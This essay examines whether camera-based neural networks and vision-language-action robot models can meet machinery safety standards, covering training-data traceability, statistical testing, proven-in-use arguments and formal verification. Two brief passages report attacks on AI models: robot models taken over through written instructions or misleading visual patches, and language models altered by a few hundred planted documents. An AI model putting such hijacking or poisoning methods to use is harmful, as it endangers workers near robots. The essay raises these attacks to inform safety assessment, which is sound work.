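The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists how much robot data several well-known models were trained on. RT-1 learned from 130,000 recorded episodes and OpenVLA from 970,000. Among later models, π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of data, LingBot-VLA from 20,000 and a version of π0.6 from "tens of thousands". Some models also learn from videos of people, and GR-2 used 38 million such clips.

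Some developers publish the proportions too. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports a training mix of 74.2% robot manipulation recordings, 7.5% navigation, 6.0% first-person recordings of people, 3.7% simulation and 3.4% general images with text. Most of the rest is object-locating exercises and questions about driving scenes. *Rho* (2026) reports 90% demonstrations and 10% vision-language data. It names some of the public collections, but the demonstrations also include proprietary recordings.

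These figures are broken down by source, so an assessor can't tell from them how many recordings show a person near the robot, let alone a person in a wheelchair. The word "curated" can also mislead. The survey uses it for OpenVLA's episodes, but choosing recordings that help a robot learn tasks is different from choosing them to match a hazard analysis.

People could review the robot recordings afterwards. One person working 1,600 hours a year would need 12.5 years to watch LingBot-VLA's 20,000 hours, so a team of 25 could finish in six months. GR-2's clips would take one person about 66 years, even if each clip lasted only ten seconds. The images and text used to train the original vision-language model are harder to review because the robot developer may not have access to them.

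### Which questions lose their answers

Suppose the factory lets a vision-language-action model drive the arm and also relies on it to stop for people. The builder can still answer some of the four questions:

| Question | Detector with specified data | Robot foundation model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is every dangerous scenario present? | Yes or no, from the labels | Unknown for the pretraining data |
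| Do the tests cover the variations? | Answerable from a list of attributes | Answerable, but the list is longer |
| Are there enough test data for every state after training? | Difficult to estimate | No sound basis for an estimate |
| Are the results stable? | Measurable, with known separation of training and test data | Measurable, but some checks on the training data are impossible |

The pretraining data have no labels for this factory's hazards, because the people who collected the data didn't know about the factory. A developer could use another network to search the recordings for wheelchairs, but finding none could mean either that the recordings contain no wheelchairs or that the network missed them.

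The builder can still assemble test pictures and check their variations, but there are more variations to check because the model responds to more things than a simple detector does. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) reports that researchers have disrupted such models, and in some cases taken control of them, with written instructions or misleading visual patches. A tester may therefore have to consider posters on the wall and slogans on work clothes.

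It is hard to estimate how much test data even a narrow detector needs. TR 5469 suggests basing the estimate on the required risk reduction, the amount of training data needed and the complexity of the surroundings. A model also trained on data from homes, roads and web pictures may have learned behaviours unrelated to the factory, and the builder has no list of where to look for them.

Stability is easier to measure. The builder can photograph the factory after the model's release, so no test picture can have been in the pretraining data. But the builder can't check the credibility of millions of web pages, or retrain the model on different parts of the data to see whether the results change. Credibility matters because a few hundred planted documents were enough to change the language models described earlier. TR 5469 also recommends smaller models where they are adequate, because large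 ones may be too sensitive to small changes in the input.

### Does careful fine-tuning restore the evidence?

Fine-tuning lets the builder control the last stage of training. The builder copies part of an existing network, adds new layers and trains the result on labelled examples from the intended application. The builder can link each example to the hazard analysis and make sure that the examples include wheelchairs, crouching people and fire protection suits. The pretrained network already recognises edges, shapes and common objects, so it needs far fewer examples than one that starts from random parameters. IET recommends reusing pretrained models when data are scarce.

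Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so any earlier proof or validation no longer applies to the finished network. This casts doubt on some engineers' hope of validating a general model once and then adapting it to each task. Even if the supplier had tested the model on a million pictures of people, the builder would have to test it again after fine-tuning it.

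The builder reuses the supplier's network to keep what it learned, so the supplier's unknown data continue to influence it, even though the supplier's test evidence no longer applies. Freezing the old parameters and training only the new layers would preserve the tests of the frozen part, but those tests wouldn't cover what the new layers do with its output. The builder also can't assume that good examples will remove a learned error, because correct pictures made the digit classifier's errors more frequent in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues.

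A curated test set is more likely to restore the evidence. Three of TR 5469's four questions concern test data, and testing covers the finished network, including anything pretraining left in it. The Fraunhofer engineers found their detectors' blind spots by testing, without knowing every picture in the training data. But someone has to think of a situation before testing it, and the builder can't consult the training data for hints about what to test.

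Fine-tuning and testing together are not a complete answer, because both can miss the same cases. If the same engineers choose both sets of pictures and forget wheelchairs, fine-tuning may include no pictures of them, and the tests will not reveal the omission.

### A program without its source

Machine builders often use software whose development they can't inspect, and they could treat a pretrained model the same way. Some developers publish a model's parameters, but these are more like a compiled program than its source code. The training data and procedure would be the closest equivalent to the source code.

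Route 3S of IEC 61508, the route for existing software, calls for requirements, tests and a precise design specification. The builder could write the requirements for the factory and carry out the tests, but the supplier couldn't provide a design specification that covers the parameters, even under a confidentiality agreement. With ordinary firmware, by contrast, the manufacturer may have good records but keep them secret.

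The route's rule on unneeded functions is also hard to meet, because a model that has learned to fold laundry has no separate module for that skill that the builder could delete. The builder can restrict the arm's speed or reach with other software, but that doesn't change the model's ability to recognise people. As with other software changes, a good service record under Route 2S would not automatically carry over after fine-tuning, since each round produces new software.

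ISO 13849-1's alternative for inaccessible firmware relies on two channels of different design. Two foundation models from different companies may not qualify, because they may share training data or components. OpenVLA was trained on a collection called Open X-Embodiment, and Rho's developers used a small part of the same collection. Other models may be built on the same vision-language model, such as PaliGemma. TR 5469 warns that comparing AI systems built from the same data will probably not reveal missing scenarios or variations, because both systems may have the same gap. Without full lists of the data, the builder can't show how different the two models are. A laser scanner in the second channel would avoid this problem, but the robot would then stop for pallets again.

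### How 324 robot models scored

Kube and colleagues, from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, examined how well published robot foundation models meet the needs of industry. They drew up 149 criteria from the literature on industrial robots and applied them to 324 models that can handle objects. They used the language model GPT-5.1 to check each model's paper against one criterion at a time, for a total of 48,276 decisions. GPT-5.1 had to answer no unless the paper contained clear evidence that the model met the criterion.

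An expert independently rated three of the papers and agreed with GPT-5.1 on 96.6% of 447 decisions. That figure overstates GPT-5.1's reliability because most answers were no. GPT-5.1 missed seven of the 31 criteria that the expert considered met. It rarely marked a criterion as met when the expert did not, so the scores are more likely to be too low than too high.

The best model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 of the 149 criteria. The 149 include 18 on safety and compliance, one of which covers safety documentation and traceability. That criterion requires developers to document the safety rules they considered, the system's internal processes and its verified compliance with standards. Only 11 of the 324 models (3.4%) met any of the safety criteria, so at least 313 failed the one on documentation and traceability. By contrast, 158 models met a criterion on accepting many kinds of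 training data.

The survey covered only research papers, so it may have missed safety records that suppliers show only to customers. Some criteria are also strict. For example, the one on documenting training data also covers how well skills transfer from simulation to real robots. The expert found that OpenVLA met none of the eleven criteria on data, even though the source of its robot episodes is public. A low score is therefore good evidence that a machine builder will find little published material to give an assessor, though it is weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

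### Could broad data still make the robot safer?

Defenders of broad training data can argue that it may cover hazards nobody thought to list. Engineers writing a data specification may forget wheelchairs, for example, but a training set of millions of web pictures probably includes many.

There is some evidence for this. *Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that LingBot-VLA improved steadily as its robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. The developers of π0.5 left out different parts of the training data and found that recordings from other robots and places were important for success in unfamiliar homes. Web data mainly helped with objects that were missing from the robot recordings, and had no statistically significant effect on overall success.

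The result for web data is less discouraging than it looks, because an average over all tasks can hide an improvement in rare cases, just as the person detector's average loss hid its failure with wheelchairs. More sources aren't always better, though. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) notes that some models trained mainly or entirely on robot data also perform well, and that the best mixture remains unknown. IET adds that even with plenty of data, a network may learn expected situations too closely and fail in unusual ones.

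These robot experiments measured task completion, which is a poor guide to whether a robot would stop for a person. A builder could test that directly by running a narrow detector and a broadly pretrained one on the same 500 new pictures of people in wheelchairs. If the narrow detector missed 60 and the broad one missed 5, the factory would have good reason to prefer the broad one, even though its developers could document far less about its training.

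## Can testing or a record of safe operation replace evidence about development?

A builder can compare two detectors on 500 new wheelchair pictures without knowing anything about their training data. An assessor could base the whole approval on such tests, measuring only how often the network fails and ignoring how it was developed. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms argue for something close to this in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023). In their view, a trustworthy AI system differs from a carelessly assembled one only in how precisely its developers define the application and whether they test the system on random samples from it. Doms works for the certification company TÜV Austria, so the idea has at least some support among certifiers.

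The main difficulty is the number of tests needed. Even if the better detector had missed none of the 500 people, the builder could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 0.6% of people in wheelchairs.

### How many hours without a failure?

Suppose a safety function fails dangerously λ times an hour on average. The chance that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below a target, a tester needs a test so long that a function failing at the target rate would have only a 5% chance of passing it:

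e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

For 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, the upper limit of PL d, this gives 3 million hours without a failure, or about 342 years on one machine running day and night. The limit for PL e, 10⁻⁷, requires ten times as long. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figures and replaces the 3 with 4.6 for 99% confidence.

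Running many machines at once shortens the wait. A thousand machines that each run for 4,000 hours a year accumulate 3 million hours in nine months and 30 million in seven and a half years. If one fails, the tester can continue but needs about 4.7 million hours instead of 3 million. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* notes that some engineers consider any systematic failure unacceptable and would fix the cause and start again.

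Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approach the problem from the other direction and ask how long a program that has never failed will keep working. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that a program survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

With no other evidence, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. An assessor who expects a million hours after such a short test must have been nearly convinced of this beforehand. That belief usually comes from evidence about how the program was developed.

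The best-known argument against testing comes from Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which considers an aircraft system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take about 114 years, even with 10,000 copies running at once. But Butler and Finelli reserve the term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour and call rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ moderate. All of PL d falls in the moderate range, so their result doesn't rule out statistical acceptance for most machinery.

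### Counting people instead of hours

A person detector that misses one person in 1,000 may sound good. If ten people an hour approach the robot, it fails

10 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻² times an hour,

or once every 100 hours. That is 10,000 times the upper limit of PL d. The comparison is only illustrative, because PFH calculations under ISO 13849-1 cover hardware faults, and a missed person is not a hardware fault. But it gives an idea of how far ordinary accuracy figures are from what engineers expect of a safety function.

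To stay below 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, the detector could miss at most one person in 10 million, and the builder would need 30 million approaches without a miss to demonstrate this. A network that answers in 20 milliseconds could process one picture from each approach in a week, but a single robot would take 3 million hours to collect the pictures. The tester also has to know the correct answer each time, as Butler and Finelli point out for software in general. Labelling all the pictures at five seconds each would take one person about 26 working years.

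A random sample of that size would include situations that engineers might not think to put in a test set built by hand. If one approach in 2,000 involves a wheelchair, the sample would contain about 15,000 such approaches. A random sample of 500 would probably contain none.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula treats each demand on the safety function as an independent trial. Successive camera frames are not independent, as the Fraunhofer example showed, so the tester has to count approaches rather than frames. Even then, 40 approaches by the same worker in the same jacket provide less evidence than 40 approaches by different people.

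Hours of operation on different machines also test many of the same conditions. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that running a million copies for an hour provides no evidence about the second hour. They give the example of a program that cannot handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run perfectly for 35,040 hours and then failed. Similarly, a fleet that collects its 3 million hours between March and November may never operate with a low winter sun shining into the cameras.

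Ladkin and Littlewood also require the program to be "effectively stateless", meaning that earlier inputs do not affect how it handles the present one. The person detector meets this condition because it scores each picture separately. The method is harder to apply to a vision-language-action model (VLA) because its movements change what its cameras see next. The tester can treat everything between two resets as a single input, but then a long run counts as only one trial.

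Someone must also notice every failure. If the robot keeps moving and the worker steps back in time, nobody is hurt and probably nobody reports it. If staff notice only one failure in ten, three million hours without a reported failure would support only a true rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is PL b rather than PL d. Analog Devices adds that backup systems can also hide failures. If a laser scanner stops the robot every time the camera misses someone, the factory will record no accidents, and staff can find the misses only with a log that compares the two devices.

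### Retraining starts the count again

Three million hours of operation are evidence about only one set of parameters. According to Daniels and Tudor, any change to the software restarts the count of hours unless the developer can justify keeping the old data. An impact analysis could justify keeping it after many changes to an ordinary program, but not after retraining, which can affect the whole network.

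A developer who retrains every month would never collect enough hours, because each new version starts from zero. In one month the fleet of 1,000 machines runs for about 333,000 hours, which at best supports a rate below 9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or PL b. The developer could run the new version alongside the old one, without letting it control the robot, and examine the cases where they disagree. This would find cases where only one version misses a person, but not cases where both do.

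Retraining a network to remove known failures may bring diminishing returns, as Littlewood and Strigini found with repairs to ordinary software. In one command and control system, the total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first and are left with rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

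A bad repair can also make the software worse, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse. They know of no other way to gain confidence in a repair than to run the program for a long time afterwards. The digit classifier showed that retraining a network carries the same risk, even with correct pictures.

### When conditions change

These hours count only if the test conditions match those in use. Ladkin and Littlewood take "match" to mean identical rather than similar, because one rare input can cause a failure. In one of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

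Ladkin and Littlewood, discussing an operating system, go further and expect the recorded inputs to recur exactly, which seems too strict. A detector's tester needs only a random sample from the same population of approaches, just as a pollster doesn't have to interview the same people who will vote. Nessler and colleagues propose that developers describe in words how to draw such a sample, precisely enough for an independent engineer to do it. For the person detector, the description would name the cameras, the kinds of factory and the hours of operation. The engineer would draw the sample after training, because information about a fixed test set eventually leaks into the development of new models.

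"Distribution shift" is a difference between the conditions a network was trained or tested in and those it later operates in. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) measures its effect on VLAs in simulation, starting from a standard set of tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. It includes 10,030 altered versions of these tasks, each changing one of seven factors (*DIVA*, 2026). Under the official rules, developers train only on the unaltered tasks. The table gives the share of altered tasks that three models completed. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports the results in the last column.

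| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | ΔWAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 56.4% | 60.9% |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% | 96.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Layout of the objects | 28.5% | 74.2% | 58.4% |

ΔWAM fails 1.8% of the time on the unaltered tasks. Changing the camera's viewpoint raises its failure rate to 39.1%, nearly 22 times as high. More testing with the original viewpoint would have made the 1.8% estimate more precise, but it would not have revealed the higher failure rate.

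The models are improving quickly but unevenly. ΔWAM is far better than OpenVLA-OFT when the arm starts in an unusual position, but somewhat worse under changed lighting and much worse when objects move. On camera changes, the best competitor in the same comparison beats ΔWAM by 14.9 percentage points. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports consistently good results under changes of wording, lighting, background and layout after training only on the standard tasks, and attributes them to the model's pretrained vision-language component. This is further evidence that broad data can help, although none of the tasks involves a person near the robot.

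A camera can also fail outright. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han et al., 2026) tested two models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T, with the picture from either of two cameras blacked out or frozen. Blacking out the camera overlooking the scene cut the success rate to 28.9% for π0.5 and 51.6% for GR00T, and blacking out the wrist camera cut it to 13.1% and 12.2%, respectively. Frozen pictures lowered success rates further, to at most 9.3%.

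Suh and colleagues also measured what the simulated arm did while failing, which matters more for safety. In one set of trials, π0.5 lost the wrist camera from the start and received either a black picture or a frozen one. The arm pressed against something with more than 100 newtons for five consecutive steps in none of the trials with a black picture and 36% of those with a frozen one. In a comparable test of GR00T, at least one joint exceeded its speed limit in 3.3% of trials with a black picture and 82% with a frozen one.

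Ordinary code can catch some of these faults. The person detector's program triggers a stop when a picture is more than 100 ms old, so it would detect a frozen camera unless the camera kept sending the same picture with new time stamps. A test engineer should therefore test both kinds of freeze.

The real-robot trials in the same study show how a record can miss failures. With the scene camera blacked out, π0.5 put a block in a bowl in nine of ten trials. In two of those nine, the arm touched something other than its target, but a log of completed tasks would list both as successes.

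### Proven in use, and the dispute about it

IEC 61508 already has a route for software with a good service record, Route 2S. An informative annex to the standard gives the necessary hours, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce. For SIL 2, the level that corresponds to PL d, it asks for 30 million hours without failure at 95% confidence. This is ten times the figure calculated above because the annex uses the lower end of the SIL 2 band, 10⁻⁷, instead of the upper end. Analog Devices suggests a possible reason: the software is only one part of the safety function and should use only a tenth of the permitted failures. (The car industry's ISO 26262 settles for 70% confidence, which reduces 30 million hours to 12 million.)

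Hours of safe operation are not enough by themselves, because the proof-from-use route still requires a proper description of the software. In its 2016 specification on reused software, IEC also warns that proof from use can be difficult when the inputs are analogue data. This plausibly applies to camera images of a factory.

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) would treat a network's errors like random hardware failures and count both toward the same limit. If a machine builder added a network to the Universal Robots arm described earlier, the limit for the added equipment would be about 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Even if the network were allowed that whole rate, with none left for the camera or the computer, showing that it met the limit would take about 3.7 million hours without a failure. Braband and Schäbe say that such hours are hard to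 accumulate in practice, so they would have assessors examine the model itself, which raises the earlier problem of reading its parameters.

Daniels and Tudor reject the whole approach for most software. They argue that programs don't corrode or wear out, and that a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time. Butler and Finelli, who are also sceptics, had answered this point long before. They argued that a program is either correct or incorrect, but its inputs come unpredictably from its surroundings, so its failures still occur at random. Likewise, the person detector may miss a crouching worker every time, but these misses occur at random because nobody knows when a worker will crouch.

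Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that Daniels and Tudor's examples break the conditions that the mathematics requires, so they show only that engineers can misuse it. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-day example a textbook mistake, because a competent tester would have sampled the dates as well. Experience at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain also supports their case. Its main software-based protection system was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, and engineers eventually used statistical testing to show with high confidence that it met this limit. By the formula above, that takes about 3,000 demands without a failure.

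Daniels and Tudor would rely on careful development and formal proof. They cite nearly 30 years in which software developed to the aviation standard never caused the loss of an airliner in passenger service by failing to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini answer that this is also a statistical argument, but a vague one. Their answer is more convincing, since anyone who trusts a development method because it has worked before is relying on a record of operation, and should state how large that record is and how similar the new product is to the old ones.

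But Daniels and Tudor are right that testing software against its requirements cannot show that the requirements are unsafe, however large the sample. They note that in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software did what its requirements specified, and the requirements were unsafe. A tester who counted failures against those requirements would have found none. Similarly, tests with people walking would never show that the robot's 2.0 m limit is too short for someone running.

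The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Daniels and Tudor accept that the statistics might work for a simple interlock without memory, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that nobody can demonstrate the aviation targets before a system enters service. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes a position between them, arguing that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. The person detector has no memory and handles separate demands, much like the reactor's protection system. But unlike the reactor's system, it has no short list of measurements, such as temperature and pressure, that describes everything it may have to react to.

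### What driverless cars can show

Self-driving cars provide the strongest argument for judging a network by its results, because nobody can write a full specification of a street either. Their early records were poor. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) reports that 40 experimental Uber cars were involved in 37 incidents in a year and a half. In March 2018, one of the cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her, but the software kept reclassifying her. Driverless passenger fleets have since built up far longer records.

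A long operating record can show that one system is safer than another. Suppose, using invented figures, that a driverless fleet covers 300 million miles and has 60 injury crashes, where human drivers on the same streets would have had 300. Chance cannot plausibly explain that difference, so a passenger would have good reason to prefer the driverless car, even if its developers could not trace a single parameter to a requirement.

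The same record looks weaker by the standards of machinery. At an average of 20 miles an hour, the fleet has driven for 15 million hours, so 60 crashes amount to 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the band for PL b. The crash rate also counts injuries, while a PFH counts dangerous failures, many of which injure nobody. The comparison with people may not apply either, because in many factories the alternative to a camera and a network is a fence or a laser scanner, which is harder to improve on than a human driver.

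A car company also has many similar vehicles that record what happens around them. A machine builder may sell 50 robots to factories with different layouts, lighting and work clothes. Even if the factories were similar enough to combine their operating hours, 50 robots running for 4,000 hours a year would need 15 years to accumulate 3 million hours.

Statistical acceptance is more realistic when the required performance level is lower or the safety function is needed less often. At PL b, which is enough for the small, slow Class I robots in ISO 10218, the same 50 robots could collect the required 300,000 hours in 18 months if nobody retrained the network. Designers can also reduce demands on the safety function by fencing people out. If only one person approached the robot every 1,000 hours, a detector that missed one person in 1,000 would fail 10⁻⁶ times an hour. The builder could then test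 the detector with about 3,000 staged approaches, as long as the people in them resembled those who might get past the fence.

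## Can a trained network be verified by proof or by looking inside it?

Even 3,000 staged approaches test a detector only on the pictures its camera takes. A mathematical proof can cover a whole range of inputs, including ones no tester tried. *Formal verification* is the search for such proofs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the problem in terms of a network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. A program called a verifier has to show that no input in the set leads to a forbidden output.

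### A proof about one ReLU

Suppose a tiny network sets a robot's speed v, in metres per second, from the distance d to the nearest person, in metres:

h = max(0, d − 1)

v = d − h

The first line is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero in the person detector's layer code. The engineers want a proof that the speed does not exceed 1.2 m/s at any distance from 0 to 3 m.

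The simplest method carries intervals through the network. If d lies between 0 and 3, then d − 1 lies between −1 and 2, and h between 0 and 2. Subtracting h from d gives a speed between −2 and 3 m/s. This range is correct but too loose to be useful, because its upper limit combines the largest d with the smallest h, which never occur together.

Better verifiers keep track of how h depends on d. Since h is never below 0 and never below d − 1, it is also never below α(d − 1) for any α from 0 to 1. Therefore

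v ≤ d − α(d − 1),

and the largest value of the right-hand side over the range is 3 − 2α. With α = 0 the limit is 3 m/s again. With α = 1 it is 1 m/s, which proves the property.

A verifier can also split the range at the point where the ReLU switches on. Below 1 m, h is 0 and the speed equals the distance, so it is at most 1 m/s. Above 1 m, h is d − 1 and the speed is exactly 1 m/s. Splitting always works in principle, but a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on/off combinations. Verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, which means they should never prove a false statement but sometimes give no answer.

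If a property is false, the verifier can look for a counterexample. Suppose the engineers also want the speed to stay below 0.3 m/s whenever a person is within 0.5 m. If the verifier finds that the network allows 0.4 m/s when a person is 0.4 m away, the engineers know the network is unsafe and have an input that shows it.

### What current tools can prove

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. The α in its name stands for the same kind of adjustable slope as in the example. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373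 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

The table shows its results on some of the problems.

| Network | What the verifier had to prove | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision (5 inputs) | Ten rules about the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Drone controller with 275 parameters | The drone returns to a stable state | 68 | 12 | 0 |
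| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | The label survives small changes to between one and all of the pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Reduced version of YOLOv2, an object detector | At least one box still finds the same object after small changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Three traffic sign classifiers | The label survives small changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

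Size alone is no longer the barrier it was. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, wrote that verifiers could handle either few neurons or few changed inputs. VGG16 has about 46 times as many parameters as the person detector, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems. The vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters but were harder, because transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. (The language model inside a vision-language-action model is usually a much larger transformer.)

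The traffic sign results show why accuracy is weak evidence of stability. Two of the three classifiers recognise more than 95% of German test signs, yet no tool could prove any of the 45 properties. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, with some loss of accuracy. One of the competition's image classifiers, trained to withstand changes of 2/255, gives correct answers 83.5% of the time, and α,β-CROWN can prove that 66.0% of its answers are both correct and stable. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

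Verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. The winner received one, on a benchmark designed to expose unsound tools. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, far more than any other tool, but it received ten penalties elsewhere. The benchmark can't show whether those 200 proofs were correct, because its designers had removed the images for which they could easily find counterexamples. An assessor would therefore have to examine the verifier as well as the network, much as assessors now examine compilers.

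Another weakness, which Ladner and colleagues point out, is that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round. A proof may therefore hold for the ideal network but fail, close to a limit, for the program in the factory. PyRAT, which came third, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Stable near one picture, or right about every person?

Most of the image problems in the competition concern robustness, which means that a small change to the input should cause only a small change in the output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) traces this interest to the discovery that even the most accurate networks could fail after changes to a picture that people couldn't see. For the person detector and one picture x of a person closer than 2.0 m, robustness means

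f(x′) ≥ 0.1 for every x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε.

This property is easy to write down, because x is a list of numbers and ε is a number. If each of the 307,200 pixels may stay the same or become one step lighter or darker, the proof covers 3³⁰⁷²⁰⁰ pictures, a number with more than 146,000 digits.

All of these pictures look the same to a person. None of them shows the worker one step to the left, because moving an arm across a bright wall changes some pixels by far more than one step. SW-1 requires something else:

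f(x) ≥ 0.1 for every x in P,

where P contains every picture that the camera could take of a person closer than 2.0 m. No formula says which pictures belong to P, so the verifier has no set to work on. Delseny and colleagues accordingly list specifiability and verifiability as separate challenges for certification. A faster verifier helps only with the second.

Even with a definition of P, the property would probably be false. Bensalem and colleagues say failures of learned models are "too easy to find" and doubt that a perfect model exists for any real application. A verifier would then return a picture of someone the network misses, which is useful to the developers but is not a proof. Because it allows no exceptions, a proof of this kind is also stricter than a performance level, which permits a small rate of failure. Bensalem and colleagues therefore propose using verification to find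 and repair weaknesses, and then relying on statistical guarantees, which require the long test campaigns described earlier.

Researchers have tried to get closer to P by describing changes in the scene instead of in pixels. In one set of competition problems, the task is to determine whether a classifier still recognises an object after the camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100, but the movements were on the order of 10 micrometres, which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers in about six millionths of a second.

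Another set uses a second network, the generator, to draw the pictures. The generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. The verifier must show that the network under test estimates the distance correctly for every picture the generator can draw within a small range of those five inputs. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of these 21 properties and disproved 12. The factory could write SW-1 in this form, with a generator that draws people, but the proof would cover only people the generator can draw.

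Robustness proofs still partly answer a question from TR 5469, whether results stay stable across inputs that a person would group together. TR 5469 refers developers to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which divides robustness tests into statistical, formal and empirical ones, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 covers the formal methods. These proofs have a practical advantage over operating hours because developers can rerun the verifier after retraining. At 100 seconds a picture, 100 computers could check all 100,000 pictures in about 28 hours. But if the network gives the wrong answer for a crouching worker, a robustness proof may show only that it gives the same wrong answer for every similar picture.

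### When engineers can write the property down

Verification is much more useful when a network has a few measured inputs. The 45 ACAS Xu networks each receive five numbers about the aircraft, so a rule can cover every combination of values within stated limits. Earlier verifiers took between seconds and days to check each rule and sometimes didn't finish. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The 47 counterexamples they found are as informative as the proofs, since each shows an input for which the network breaks a rule.

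The drone controller has to meet a requirement from control theory called Lyapunov stability. Engineers find a quantity, similar to energy, that is zero when the drone is in the desired state and positive otherwise. If the controller always makes this quantity fall, the drone must settle into that state. Engineers can state this requirement for a whole region of positions and speeds without collecting any images. However, the proof is about a model of the drone. In this benchmark, the model is a small network trained to imitate the drone's physics, so engineers also need evidence that the imitation is accurate.

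Other networks in the competition have requirements from engineering practice. One predicts when an aircraft component will wear out, and its estimate has to stay within an expected range as long as the sensor readings stay within theirs. Another predicts settings for a power grid, and the verifier checks whether voltages and line loads can exceed their limits by more than a tolerance.

A proof over the whole input range comes close to filling the gap in the traceability table. An assessor could link a speed limit to the proof, and the proof to a particular parameter file, without understanding any single parameter. This would suit networks that replace a known algorithm, such as the one that recommends cruising altitudes. It would also suit a robot's speed controller, although a programmer could often write one in a few lines without a network.

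Networks that take instructions in ordinary language are harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that has access only to inputs and outputs may have to try every possible text in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-piece instructions. The paper concludes that verification needs a restricted set of inputs, such as a formal grammar. A factory could limit a vision-language-action model to 50 fixed commands. This would solve the problem for text, but not for camera images.

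### What an explanation would have to show

Interpretability research studies how a network reaches its answers. A heat map, for example, marks the parts of a picture or network that contributed most to a score. Another method, which does not require access to the network's parameters, covers random parts of the picture and records how the score changes. In large language models, researchers look for patterns of internal activity that accompany a concept, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the answer changes.

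Such methods can help show what the person detector has learned from trolleys. Suppose it stops for a person in a wheelchair, and the heat map highlights the wheels. An engineer can then test the detector with an empty trolley, and with a person in a wheelchair whose wheels are hidden behind a pallet. If the detector misses the person, the test confirms a dangerous fault, and the assessor doesn't have to trust the heat map that led the engineer to it.

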